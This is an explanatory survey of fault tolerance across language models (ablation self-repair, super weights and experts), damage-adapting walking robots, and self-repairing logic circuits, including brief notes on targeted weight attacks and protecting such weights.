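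Some compensation occurred even when no attention or feed-forward layer remained to react. It came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the scores. Different parts often push the stream in the same direction, so removing one shrinks it, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what is left. Suppose a token's score is 10 and the silenced head contributed 0.5. If normalisation enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the new score is 9.69, and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

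Rushing and Nanda traced another part of this compensation, which researchers call self-repair, to neurons that normally oppose earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Silencing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the compensation, but they differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

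Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of only switching this signal off, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much later units supported the correct verdict. For most units, the result was close to a straight line:

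contribution = b + γλ

Here b is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. If b is −0.2 and γ is −1, the unit lowers the correct verdict's score by 1.2 in the intact model and by only 0.2 when the signal is absent. Someone who compared just these two cases would mistake the difference of 1.0 for a repair, although the unit followed the same rule in both.

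Of the 81 units tested across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, meaning that they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less when it weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the units' contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. In this account, an ordinary ablation changes the signal by an uncontrolled amount that differs from prompt to prompt, which could explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda saw.

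Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does. Their evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and they chose units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the straight-line rule may not hold when a model writes freely.

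### Compensation without training for damage

Dropout was an early suspected cause of backups in language models. This training method switches off random units so that a network can't depend too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. They suggested that training might occasionally break parts by accident and so favour networks with backups, but called this a conjecture.

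Another possibility is that compensation is a side effect of the network's normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. The pattern emerged during training as the models learned to predict text. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. They think that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, losing a layer also removes the need to correct it, which reduces the damage. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, does not show the pattern but does compensate for silenced heads.

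Rushing and Nanda favour a broader hypothesis in which each layer improves a draft of the answer. If an early head normally copies a name into the draft, later heads that could do the same do not need to. If the early head is silenced, one of the later heads copies the name instead. In support of this, some heads that seemed to be only backups in one task copy names on their own in other text. These heads are an example of degeneracy, since their abilities overlap only in some conditions. Other heads, including some that perform very basic operations, do not seem to have substitutes.

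### Deleting whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The damaged models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and Lad and colleagues suggest this is because it extends the step that turns tokens into numbers, so every later layer depends on it.

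They attribute much of the robustness to residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. In a network without them, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so deleting a layer cuts the only route through the network. Residual connections create many routes, and most of the useful ones may be short. A route that uses 5 of 24 layers has a 19 in 24 chance of avoiding a layer deleted at random.

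*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a comparison that supports this explanation. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that image networks with residual connections withstood the loss of a layer even without training for it, while networks without such connections did not. Lashley's idea therefore describes a model's middle layers fairly well, but not its first layer.

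How redundant the layers appear depends on the test and the type of model. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that swapping neighbouring layers in a 24-layer version of GPT-2 made little difference for 22 of the 23 pairs, the exception being the first two layers. A swap keeps both layers in the model, so it can show that their order hardly matters, but not that the model could do without either. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found similar recovery in networks that make predictions from tables of data, but one of them typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

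### One weight among billions

A model that can lose a whole layer may still depend on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding in several models. The table shows the results for Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about 7 billion weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

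| Change to the model | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, but its main product restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81% as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, the model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

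The super weight is in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies a number that is already large. The resulting enormous value enters the residual stream and reaches nearly all later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. Residual connections make the model robust to losing a middle layer, but they also let all later layers depend on this one value. Losing it affects those layers together, which is a common-mode failure and may be why they can't compensate.

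In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain that such values appear at only a few tokens, often the first in the text, and act as a built-in constant. A head must divide all its attention among the available tokens, even when none is useful. The constant helps the head send unneeded attention to an uninformative token, called an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes neuron 7890 in Llama 2, which reacts strongly to the first token. Its number matches the position of the super weight that Yu and colleagues listed for that model.

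Restoring the enormous value recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. The other five recovered only 31% of their combined loss.

This dependence may be avoidable. Sun and colleagues suppressed the enormous values by changing the network's design, without making it worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that these values do not form if designers supply explicit constants for attention to use. These findings do not establish whether such a model can survive the loss of any single weight.

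### Newer models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed the collapse in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). In five others, including newer Llama models, setting the two largest weights to zero had no effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have super weights. But they may have removed the wrong weights in these models, because they chose them by size alone. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for the enormous values, and warned that a super weight is not always the largest.

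Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 79% to 0%, while removing randomly chosen experts left it at 78%. The ten experts produce the enormous values that attention sinks depend on. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so a test of ordinary text prediction would have greatly understated the damage.

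Single weights seem to matter less in mixture-of-experts models. In a small company study, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) set suspected super weights to zero in several of these models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text, and the weights responsible were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that spreading work across experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this explanation.

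### Random and targeted damage

Random tests almost never reveal these weak points. Setting 7,000 randomly chosen weights to zero in a model with 7 billion has a one in a million chance of including one particular weight. Removing ten random experts from DeepSeek-R1 has about a 0.6% chance of including any of the critical ten. A developer could run a hundred such trials and easily conclude that the model can safely lose any ten experts.

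Random trials are still the right way to estimate harm from cosmic rays, which strike at random. But they are little help in estimating the harm from an attacker who can alter a model's memory. Such an attacker could target super weights, whose positions in common open models Yu and colleagues have published. They found the super weights in the same positions after developers had trained the models further to follow instructions. Theorists use the term "robust yet fragile" for this combination of tolerance to random damage and sensitivity to targeted damage.

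A defender can use the same list to choose what to protect. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, so software could keep spare copies of them and check them constantly with very little storage or computation. Protecting ten whole experts would take more storage, but still far less than a second copy of the model.

### Why this is not healing

Nudo's monkeys took weeks to regain their dexterity, whereas a damaged language model compensates while producing the next token. Its weights stay the same, so it doesn't improve further over later prompts unless it is retrained.

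"Self-repair" is therefore a misleading name, because nothing restores the missing part. The silenced head is a fault, the altered residual stream is an error, and later layers sometimes shrink that error before it becomes a failure, which is fault tolerance. The model doesn't need to detect the damage to do this. Normalisation divides by whatever total it receives, and an opposing neuron pushes back less whether an experimenter silenced its target or the target is inactive on that prompt.

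The closest parallel in neuroscience is Makin and Krakauer's view that the brain recovers by strengthening existing pathways. A model with fixed weights can use such pathways but cannot strengthen them.

### Inferring a part's job by removing it

Compensation makes ablation a less reliable way to find out what a part does. If either of two heads can supply a fact, removing only one changes nothing, so both look useless until someone removes them together. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, because a model like Llama-7B has 1,024 heads and therefore 523,776 pairs. A developer who deletes a part to remove an unwanted ability could also find that another part still provides it.

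Rushing and Nanda are less worried about experiments that only sort parts into important and unimportant. Compensation is usually incomplete, and the most important parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Borderline parts could end up in the wrong group.

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance or mislead researchers about its function. Setting a head's output to zero may put the network in a state that no real text would produce, so the result may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda recommend substituting realistic output or holding normalisation fixed during the test. Removing the super weight makes common words such as "the" much more likely, but that doesn't mean the weight's function is to suppress them.

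A part's importance also does not show whether training it will improve the model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of a small model, which they treated as super weights, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

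## Robots that relearn to walk after damage

A damaged language model carries on with whatever its fixed weights can still do, but a walking robot that loses part of a leg usually has to move differently, because its old gait may now turn it in circles or tip it over. Engineers traditionally gave robots sensors to diagnose faults and a prepared plan for each one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out that this fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody wrote the right plan. Their experiment, which *Nature* published in 2015, and an earlier one from 2006 showed two ways to do without such plans.

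### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that starts without knowing how its parts fit together. It has eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it works out its shape by repeating a loop:

1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. A program searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
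3. The program then looks for a new movement on which these 15 models disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models to fit the result.

A movement is informative when the models predict different results for it. Suppose some models have a long front leg and others a short one. A movement that tilts both kinds by 5 degrees can't help distinguish them, but one that tilts them by 5 and 12 degrees will give evidence against one kind. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model, searches for a gait that moves it forward in simulation, and runs that gait on the real robot.

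The robot inferred the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose movements at random. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 cm long. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot estimated the new length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the two random versions. It then planned a new gait and moved forward again.

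When diagnosing the damage, the program could change the sizes of the limbs in its models but not how they were connected, so its search was limited from the start to the right kind of injury. The comparison measured how accurately the robot inferred its body, not how well it walked afterwards.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), a robot arm with a bent part corrects its learned model of its own body by training on new data. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such self-models can handle very large changes and work with general-purpose planning methods, but can need a lot of data.

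### A map of ways to walk

Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot relearns to walk without diagnosing the damage. Most of the computation happens before the robot is damaged. Its gait depends on 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. To make the search manageable, the researchers classified gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types.

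A program called MAP-Elites fills in this map using a simulation of the undamaged robot. It starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes some of its numbers at random, simulates the result for five seconds and checks which type it belongs to. The new gait replaces the one stored for that type if it is faster. The program therefore keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type, such as those that barely use the left middle leg, whereas an ordinary search would keep only the fastest gait overall. After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

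When the robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for uncertainty, and measures its real speed with a camera. After the first trial, the prediction for every gait in the map changes as follows:

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed)

Here k measures how similar a gait is to the one just tried. If d is the distance between the two gaits in the map, then with the researchers' settings

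k = (1 + a + a²/3) × e⁻ᵃ, where a = √5 × d/0.4

In this example, which uses invented speeds, the robot has lost a leg and first tries a gait that was designed to keep that leg on the ground 75% of the time. The predicted speed was 0.32 metres per second, but the robot manages only 0.04, a shortfall of 0.28. The table shows what happens to three gaits that differ from the first only in how they use the missing leg.

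| Planned ground time for the missing leg | Prediction before the trial (m/s) | k | Prediction after the trial (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (the gait tried) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The last of the four gaits has gone from least to most promising. One failure lowered the predicted performance of a whole family of gaits, even though the robot has not detected that a leg is missing. After more trials, the calculation combines all the results.

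The search stops after 20 trials, or sooner if the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. For example, if the fourth gait reaches 0.22 m/s, the robot keeps it unless the map still predicts more than 0.24 m/s for another gait. Each disappointing trial lowers this threshold, so the robot can end up with a slow gait if the map predicts nothing much faster.

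### Eight trials in about a minute

Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests in each of six conditions. The table lists median speeds after the search and those of a standard hand-designed gait that did not adapt.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
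| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds. Nine in ten recoveries took between 3 and 16 trials, and only 2 of the 240 tests reached the limit of 20. The hand-designed gait shows how much harm the damage did, but it isn't an alternative way to recover. A fairer test, in simulation, removed parts of the recovery method one at a time. Without the map, a similar search through the 36 numbers failed to find a working gait.

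The researchers also damaged the joints of a robotic arm in 14 ways and had it reach for a bin. It succeeded every time in 12 of the 14 conditions, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two, because the movements it needed were not in the map.

### What injured animals do

The 2006 robot diagnoses its damage and then plans how to move, while the 2015 robot searches for a gait that works without diagnosing the damage. Cully and colleagues compare their method to the way an injured animal tries different limps to find the one that hurts least, which it can do without knowing which bone is broken.

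But some animals seem to need neither diagnosis nor search. In *Unsupervised learning reveals rapid gait adaptation after leg loss and regrowth*, Kane, Quinn and colleagues (2025) filmed a few young tarantulas that had never lost a leg. They induced each spider to shed two of four legs that normally move together, which should disrupt its gait most. The spiders switched to new gaits immediately, with "no evidence of learning", and regained their old speed within a day. *Rapid recovery of locomotor performance after leg loss in harvestmen* found that harvestmen, long-legged relatives of spiders, ran as fast as before after losing one or two legs, unless both were walking legs on the same side. A six-legged robot in *A Minimal Model Describing Hexapedal Interlimb Coordination* may be a closer match for these animals, since it kept walking without its middle legs using local rules for each leg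 instead of a central planner.

Kane and colleagues cite field surveys in which 5% to 40% of spiders were missing at least one leg, so spiders have had plenty of opportunity to evolve a response. In Woods's terms, such a response is robustness. Trial and error should be more valuable for injuries that neither evolution nor a designer has prepared for.

The stored map resembles degeneracy. Its gaits all move the intact robot forward, but they differ in structure and depend on different legs, so damage that ruins some leaves others usable. The resemblance is limited to the gaits, however, because they all run on the same motors, camera and computer. The map is also diverse only in the ways its designers chose to measure.

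### Recovering without a reset

In many learning experiments, someone puts the robot back at a starting point after each trial. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) argues that such a robot is not learning autonomously. The paper's method let a damaged six-legged robot choose among hundreds of simulated behaviours while it kept moving towards a series of targets.

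Short trials can also mislead, because a gait that works for a second may fail soon after. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated longer runs in advance to learn which gaits last, then used those predictions to guide trials of under two seconds. The measure of success was broader than speed:

quality = (speed × straightness × energy efficiency × stability)^¼

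Each score runs from 0 to 1, relative to an undamaged robot. A gait that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on three measures but 0.1 on straightness gets 0.50 overall, whereas a simple average would give 0.68.

Across 108 simulated tasks, Kim's method produced final gaits whose quality was 0.106 higher than with a search modelled on the 2015 method, and 0.086 higher than with no adaptation. The older style of search therefore did slightly worse than leaving the gait alone. However, it had only 24 gaits to choose from, compared with 13,000 in the 2015 method, and Kim does not present it as a reproduction of the original. Kim's method also received a description of the damage, which the other search did not. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a diagnosis that a real robot would have to make itself.

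Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Cully, tried to do without the simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, their four-legged robot built its repertoire from five hours of real movement, then searched it after damage. The robot did better than the alternatives in three of five real damage conditions and five of nine simulated ones. When whole legs failed in simulation, a rival method with just eight gaits, all close to the best possible, did better. Grillotti and colleagues explain that many of their gaits relied on the same limbs, so one injury could spoil them together, a common-mode failure that a large repertoire does not prevent.

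*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a harder test, with an unfamiliar soft-bodied robot, a new fault, no stored repertoire and only nine trials. Each body's score is the worse of its results under two patterns of damage, so a lucky recovery from one can't make up for a failure to recover from the other.

### Controllers that adapt while walking

Several recent controllers adapt without a separate search phase. For *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single network on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies in simulation. The network has the same type of architecture as a language model. It adapts using a record of recent sensor readings and commands, much as a language model uses a prompt, while its weights stay fixed. One version can draw on about 18 seconds of experience.

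When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. The network controlling it had not been trained on any three-legged robots. After they cut off its lower legs, the robot stepped in place at first, then moved forward by swinging its thighs widely. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's main text, but tens of seconds according to a caption. The researchers presented these trials as demonstrations and did not report success rates. In larger simulated tests on ten unfamiliar but undamaged robots, the network scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, close to the 0.99 scored by controllers trained for each body.

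Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, changed the robot's body as well as its controller. Each leg module has its own motor, battery and processor, and can roll along on its own. They trained one controller to imitate four specialist controllers, one for the intact five-module robot and three for different amputations. The controller received no information about which modules were missing. On the real robot, it moved further than the original controller after three amputations at cut points that were not used in training, including one that left a single module. It was also about as fast as the original on the intact robot. But the robot can't reattach a lost module, so rebuilding it is still a maintenance task.

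Other controllers are trained to handle a list of expected faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers cases up to the loss of both hind legs, when a four-legged robot has to drag its body. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), Gravina, Rossini and colleagues worked with a 68 kg robot, which is too heavy for the rapid corrective steps that small robots often use. Their controller learns to adjust the robot's stepping rate when a motor loses power. They tested it on uneven ground in simulation, but only on flat ground with the real robot.

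### What has to keep working

Nearly all of these methods depend on extensive preparation with an intact body. Liu and colleagues used about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for one robot requires. Grillotti and colleagues avoided simulation, but a person had to bring their robot back whenever it left the test area. Preparation helps less the more a damaged robot differs from the bodies its designers simulated.

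Speed is also a poor measure of how well a robot can do its job. In the 2015 experiment, a gait that was fast for five seconds would score well even if it ground down a broken joint, whereas pain would discourage an animal from using it. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that most studies of fault-tolerant walking evaluate only the walking. If the robot has an arm, a failed leg motor can also stop the arm from reaching its target.

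The sensors and the computer have to keep working too. Cully and colleagues' robot counted implausible distance readings as zero, so a broken camera could make every gait look like a failure. A user also had to decide how large a drop in performance should start the search. Yu and colleagues criticise the 2006 and 2015 robots for having a single point of failure, but their own robot received its commands over WiFi from a remote computer, so a fault in that computer would stop every leg. They say the controller is small enough to run on a module's own chip instead.

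## Circuits that repair themselves

The robots that relearn to walk can do so only if their computers are undamaged. A spacecraft's computer may fail where no technician can reach it. Since the 1990s, some engineers have tried to build circuits that repair themselves. They borrow ideas from embryos, whose cells all carry the same instructions for building the body, and from animals such as salamanders, which can regrow a lost limb.

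### A complete plan in every cell

Much of this work uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic an engineer can change after manufacture by loading new settings. In *Embryonics*, Mange, Sanchez and colleagues (1998) designed an FPGA as a grid of identical cells. Each cell holds the whole grid's settings, which they called the genome. A cell calculates its coordinates by adding one to those of its neighbours to the west and south, then looks up the settings for that position.

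*Toward Robust Integrated Circuits* (Mange, Sipper and colleagues, 2000) describes a later version that detects faults by duplicating its smallest elements and comparing their outputs. If a cell can't fix a fault with its own spare elements, the chip switches off that cell's whole column, and every function to the right of the fault moves one column over. Any cell can take on any function because it already holds all the settings. But this is still fixed redundancy like von Neumann's, and repair stops when the spare columns run out.

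Other engineers of the time evolved their circuits with a program that tried random variations of a chip's settings, kept the best and varied them again. The same kind of search can find a way around a fault, but Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* that it has to start afresh for each circuit and needs a great deal of computation as circuits grow. They instead search once, during training, for a rule that can quickly repair many kinds of damage.

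### Growing a lizard

Their method extends neural cellular automata, which Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues introduced in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020). Gács designed by hand the single rule that every cell in his cellular automata follows, but in neural cellular automata a small neural network learns the rule.

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so the network can use them for signals between cells. At each step, the network receives a cell's 16 numbers and estimates of how each one changes across the neighbouring cells, horizontally and vertically. It uses these 48 values to calculate a small change to each of the 16 numbers. The network has about 8,000 weights, which all cells share. A random half of the cells update at each step, so the pattern can't depend on a shared clock.

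Training starts with a single living cell, runs the rule for dozens of steps, compares the result with a target picture such as a green lizard, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. At first, this produced rules that could grow the picture but not always maintain it. When run for longer, some patterns died and others never stopped growing. The researchers then started training from a pool of 1,024 patterns saved from earlier rounds, so that the rule also learned to maintain and correct a finished picture.

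Some of these rules could already regrow missing parts. The lizard recovered well from cuts, while other patterns reacted unpredictably. To make recovery reliable, the researchers erased random circles from some of the patterns before each training round. The new rules coped much better with damage, including rectangular cuts that were absent from their training. Some patterns coped by growing spare parts. Mordvintsev said in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* that a pattern trained to withstand damage to its eyes might grow a third one.

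Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, measured recovery as

recovery = (error after damage − final error) / (error after damage − error before damage)

A full recovery scores 100%, and no recovery scores 0%. The rules scored between 59% and 98%, depending on how the cells gathered information from their neighbours. Without the pool, one rule scored −196%, so an error that damage had raised from 0 to 10 would have kept rising to about 30. Each rule is compared with its own undamaged picture, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate final picture. The rule that scored 59% ended up closer to the target than one that scored 85%, because its picture was better before the damage. Ordinary networks that produce the whole picture in one pass scored 100%. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) adds that regrowth of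 textures becomes less reliable as the damaged area gets larger.

Repair involves many cells beyond those around the wound. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, cut a small hole in a lizard of about 500 cells and blocked small updates in all cells beyond a certain distance from the hole. The lizard recovered normally only if about 74% of its cells could still make these updates.

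### A gate as a table

Barylli and colleagues replaced the coloured cells with logic gates. Each gate is a truth table stored in memory, which lists the gate's output for every combination of inputs. A two-input gate's table has four entries. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the gate computes AND. Changing the entries changes what the gate computes without changing the wiring.

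Suppose a small circuit should output 1 only when two inputs, x and y, are both 1. Gates A and B each receive x and y, and gate C receives the outputs of A and B. At first, A computes the answer, B passes on x, and C copies A's output. Then A breaks and always outputs 0.

| Gate | Inputs | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 before the fault | Outputs after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x, y | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (stuck) |
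| B | x, y | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| C | A, B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Until the repair, the circuit always outputs 0, which is right for three of the four inputs but useless. The repair gives A's function to B and makes C copy B. This is possible only because B had no essential function.

Other repairs would work equally well. C no longer receives a 1 from A, so the last two entries in its table can hold any values. B could also compute the opposite of AND if C reversed it. In total, eight combinations of tables for B and C restore the function.

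### One rule for every gate

Barylli and colleagues trained a neural network to find such repairs. Their gates have four inputs, so each table has 16 entries. A gate's state consists of its table, 64 numbers of working memory and its depth in the circuit. At each step, the network combines this state with the states of the gates wired to it, then calculates changes to the table and the memory. Every gate uses the same network, which is similar to those behind language models but smaller. Information passes only along the wires, in both directions, so the effects of a fault spread one wire per step.

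Training works by small adjustments, which are impossible if a table entry can only be 0 or 1. During training, therefore, the entries and signals can take any value in between. For a two-input gate with inputs a and b and table entries t, the output is

output = (1 − a)(1 − b)t₀₀ + (1 − a)b t₀₁ + a(1 − b)t₁₀ + ab t₁₁

If both inputs are 1, the output depends only on t₁₁. If t₁₁ is 0.6 and the correct output is 1, t₁₁ should be higher. Training traces the error from t₁₁ back to the weights of the repair network and adjusts them so that the network will raise t₁₁ itself next time. Rounding the finished entries to 0 or 1 gives ordinary digital logic.

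As with the lizard, the network trains on a pool, in this case of circuits at different stages of completion. The researchers damage some of the circuits and regularly replace others with blank ones, whose gates just pass on an input. The network's score depends on whether the circuit gives the right outputs, so any set of tables that produces them is acceptable.

### Results by type of fault

The main test circuits have 240 gates in three layers, plus 12 inputs and 12 outputs. The researchers simulated them on three tasks: reversing the order of 12 bits, adding two six-bit numbers and multiplying two six-bit numbers. They compared the local rule with ordinary gradient optimisation, which adjusts all of one circuit's tables at once, with full knowledge of the errors. They expected the local rule to do no better than this.

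| Test | Local repair rule | Gradient optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Building an undamaged circuit, fixed wiring | 100% for reversal, 96% for addition, 84% for multiplication | almost the same |
| Permanent loss of 10% of gates at once, fixed wiring | recovers to about 97% | recovers more fully |
| Reversible errors in a perfect adding circuit | over 99.99%, after 26 steps | takes 300 steps |
| New random wiring for each circuit | good at reversal, never exact at addition or multiplication | still works, by optimising each circuit afresh |

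These percentages count individual output bits, so they can overstate how often a whole answer is correct. With 12 bits per answer, 97% accuracy means that between 3% and 36% of answers contain a mistake, depending on whether the wrong bits occur together. At 84%, the average product has nearly two wrong bits. But gradient optimisation did no better at multiplication, so the repair rule is not the only limit.

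The rule did best with reversible errors, such as bits flipped by radiation. The researchers trained it on damage to 40 gates at a time, about 17% of the circuit, and the circuit still recovered when the damage was five times as large. With over 99.99% of bits correct, at most about one answer in 800 is wrong. The rule's steps involve different computations from those of gradient optimisation, so the step counts don't show that the rule is faster.

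Permanent faults are harder to recover from because the broken gates can't be used again. When 20% of gates failed, a rule trained without damage kept only part of the circuit's function. A rule trained with damage performed almost as well as gradient optimisation, but built slightly less accurate circuits when no gates were broken. This is robustness in Woods's sense, since the designers chose the kind of damage in advance.

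Random wiring tests whether the rule has learned to repair circuits in general or only the one it trained on. The failure at arithmetic suggests that general repair is much harder. The results for random wiring also come from a single training run. A rule trained on random wirings did work on wider circuits, and its accuracy improved as they grew from 264 gates and inputs to more than 450, whereas a rule trained on one fixed wiring failed at any other size. Deeper circuits remain a problem for both rules.

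### The same function in a new arrangement

After reversible damage, the rule consistently found different tables that computed the same function, although it could in principle have restored every table exactly. To explore this, Barylli and colleagues damaged 40 gates in a smaller adding circuit, let the rule repair it, damaged the repaired circuit again, and so on, following several branches. They collected 50,000 working circuits, which fell into distinct groups. Circuits repaired by gradient optimisation formed one group around the original.

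The researchers call this degeneracy, and compare it with the way cells can get energy through different chemical pathways. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives a more visual example. Eight to ten cells normally form the ring of a newt's kidney tubule. If experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer cells form the same ring, and a single enormous cell can bend to form it alone. The repaired circuits all do the same job while they are intact, but they may differ in which further faults would break them. Some differences may be trivial, like the unused entries in gate C's table.

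New arrangements are a problem for aircraft or medical electronics, where regulators approve a specific design. A chip that has rewritten its tables no longer matches that design, so it needs another check. A circuit with 12 inputs is easy to check, because a tester can try all 4,096 combinations. With 64 inputs there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to try at a billion per second. Barylli and colleagues note that the repaired circuits are still ordinary logic, so a program could instead prove that they compute the right function. The device would then need to carry that program, a precise specification and a processor reliable enough to run the proof.

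Checking only the damaged area would not be enough, because the rule changed about the same share of table entries however many gates had been damaged. This suggests that the rule steers every circuit towards arrangements it learned in training. Gradient optimisation changed fewer entries when there was less damage. The embryo-inspired chips are even easier to check, because a repair moves known settings to known places. *A Self-Healing Hardware Architecture for Safety-Critical Digital Embedded Devices* (2019) describes a biologically inspired design for nuclear power plants that also restricts how the system can behave, to make it easier to verify.

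### Where the correct function is stored

A circuit can't be repaired without some record of what it should do. In the fixed-wiring experiments, the rule needed no signal about errors, so its weights must have contained that record. Likewise, the weights of the lizard's rule contain a record of the lizard. Pezzulo and Levin argue that groups of living cells also store a target anatomy and restore it after injury, but biologists don't yet know how cells determine what to build and when to stop.

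The repair method gives its most accurate results for reversible errors, where it is least needed. Reloading the circuit's tables from a protected copy would be much simpler and would restore the approved design exactly. Operators of FPGAs in space already rewrite the chips' settings this way. All the tables in the main test circuit take up about 500 bytes. In the repair network, a standard attention step of the width the researchers used has about 65,000 weights, which at one byte each is over 100 times the size of the tables.

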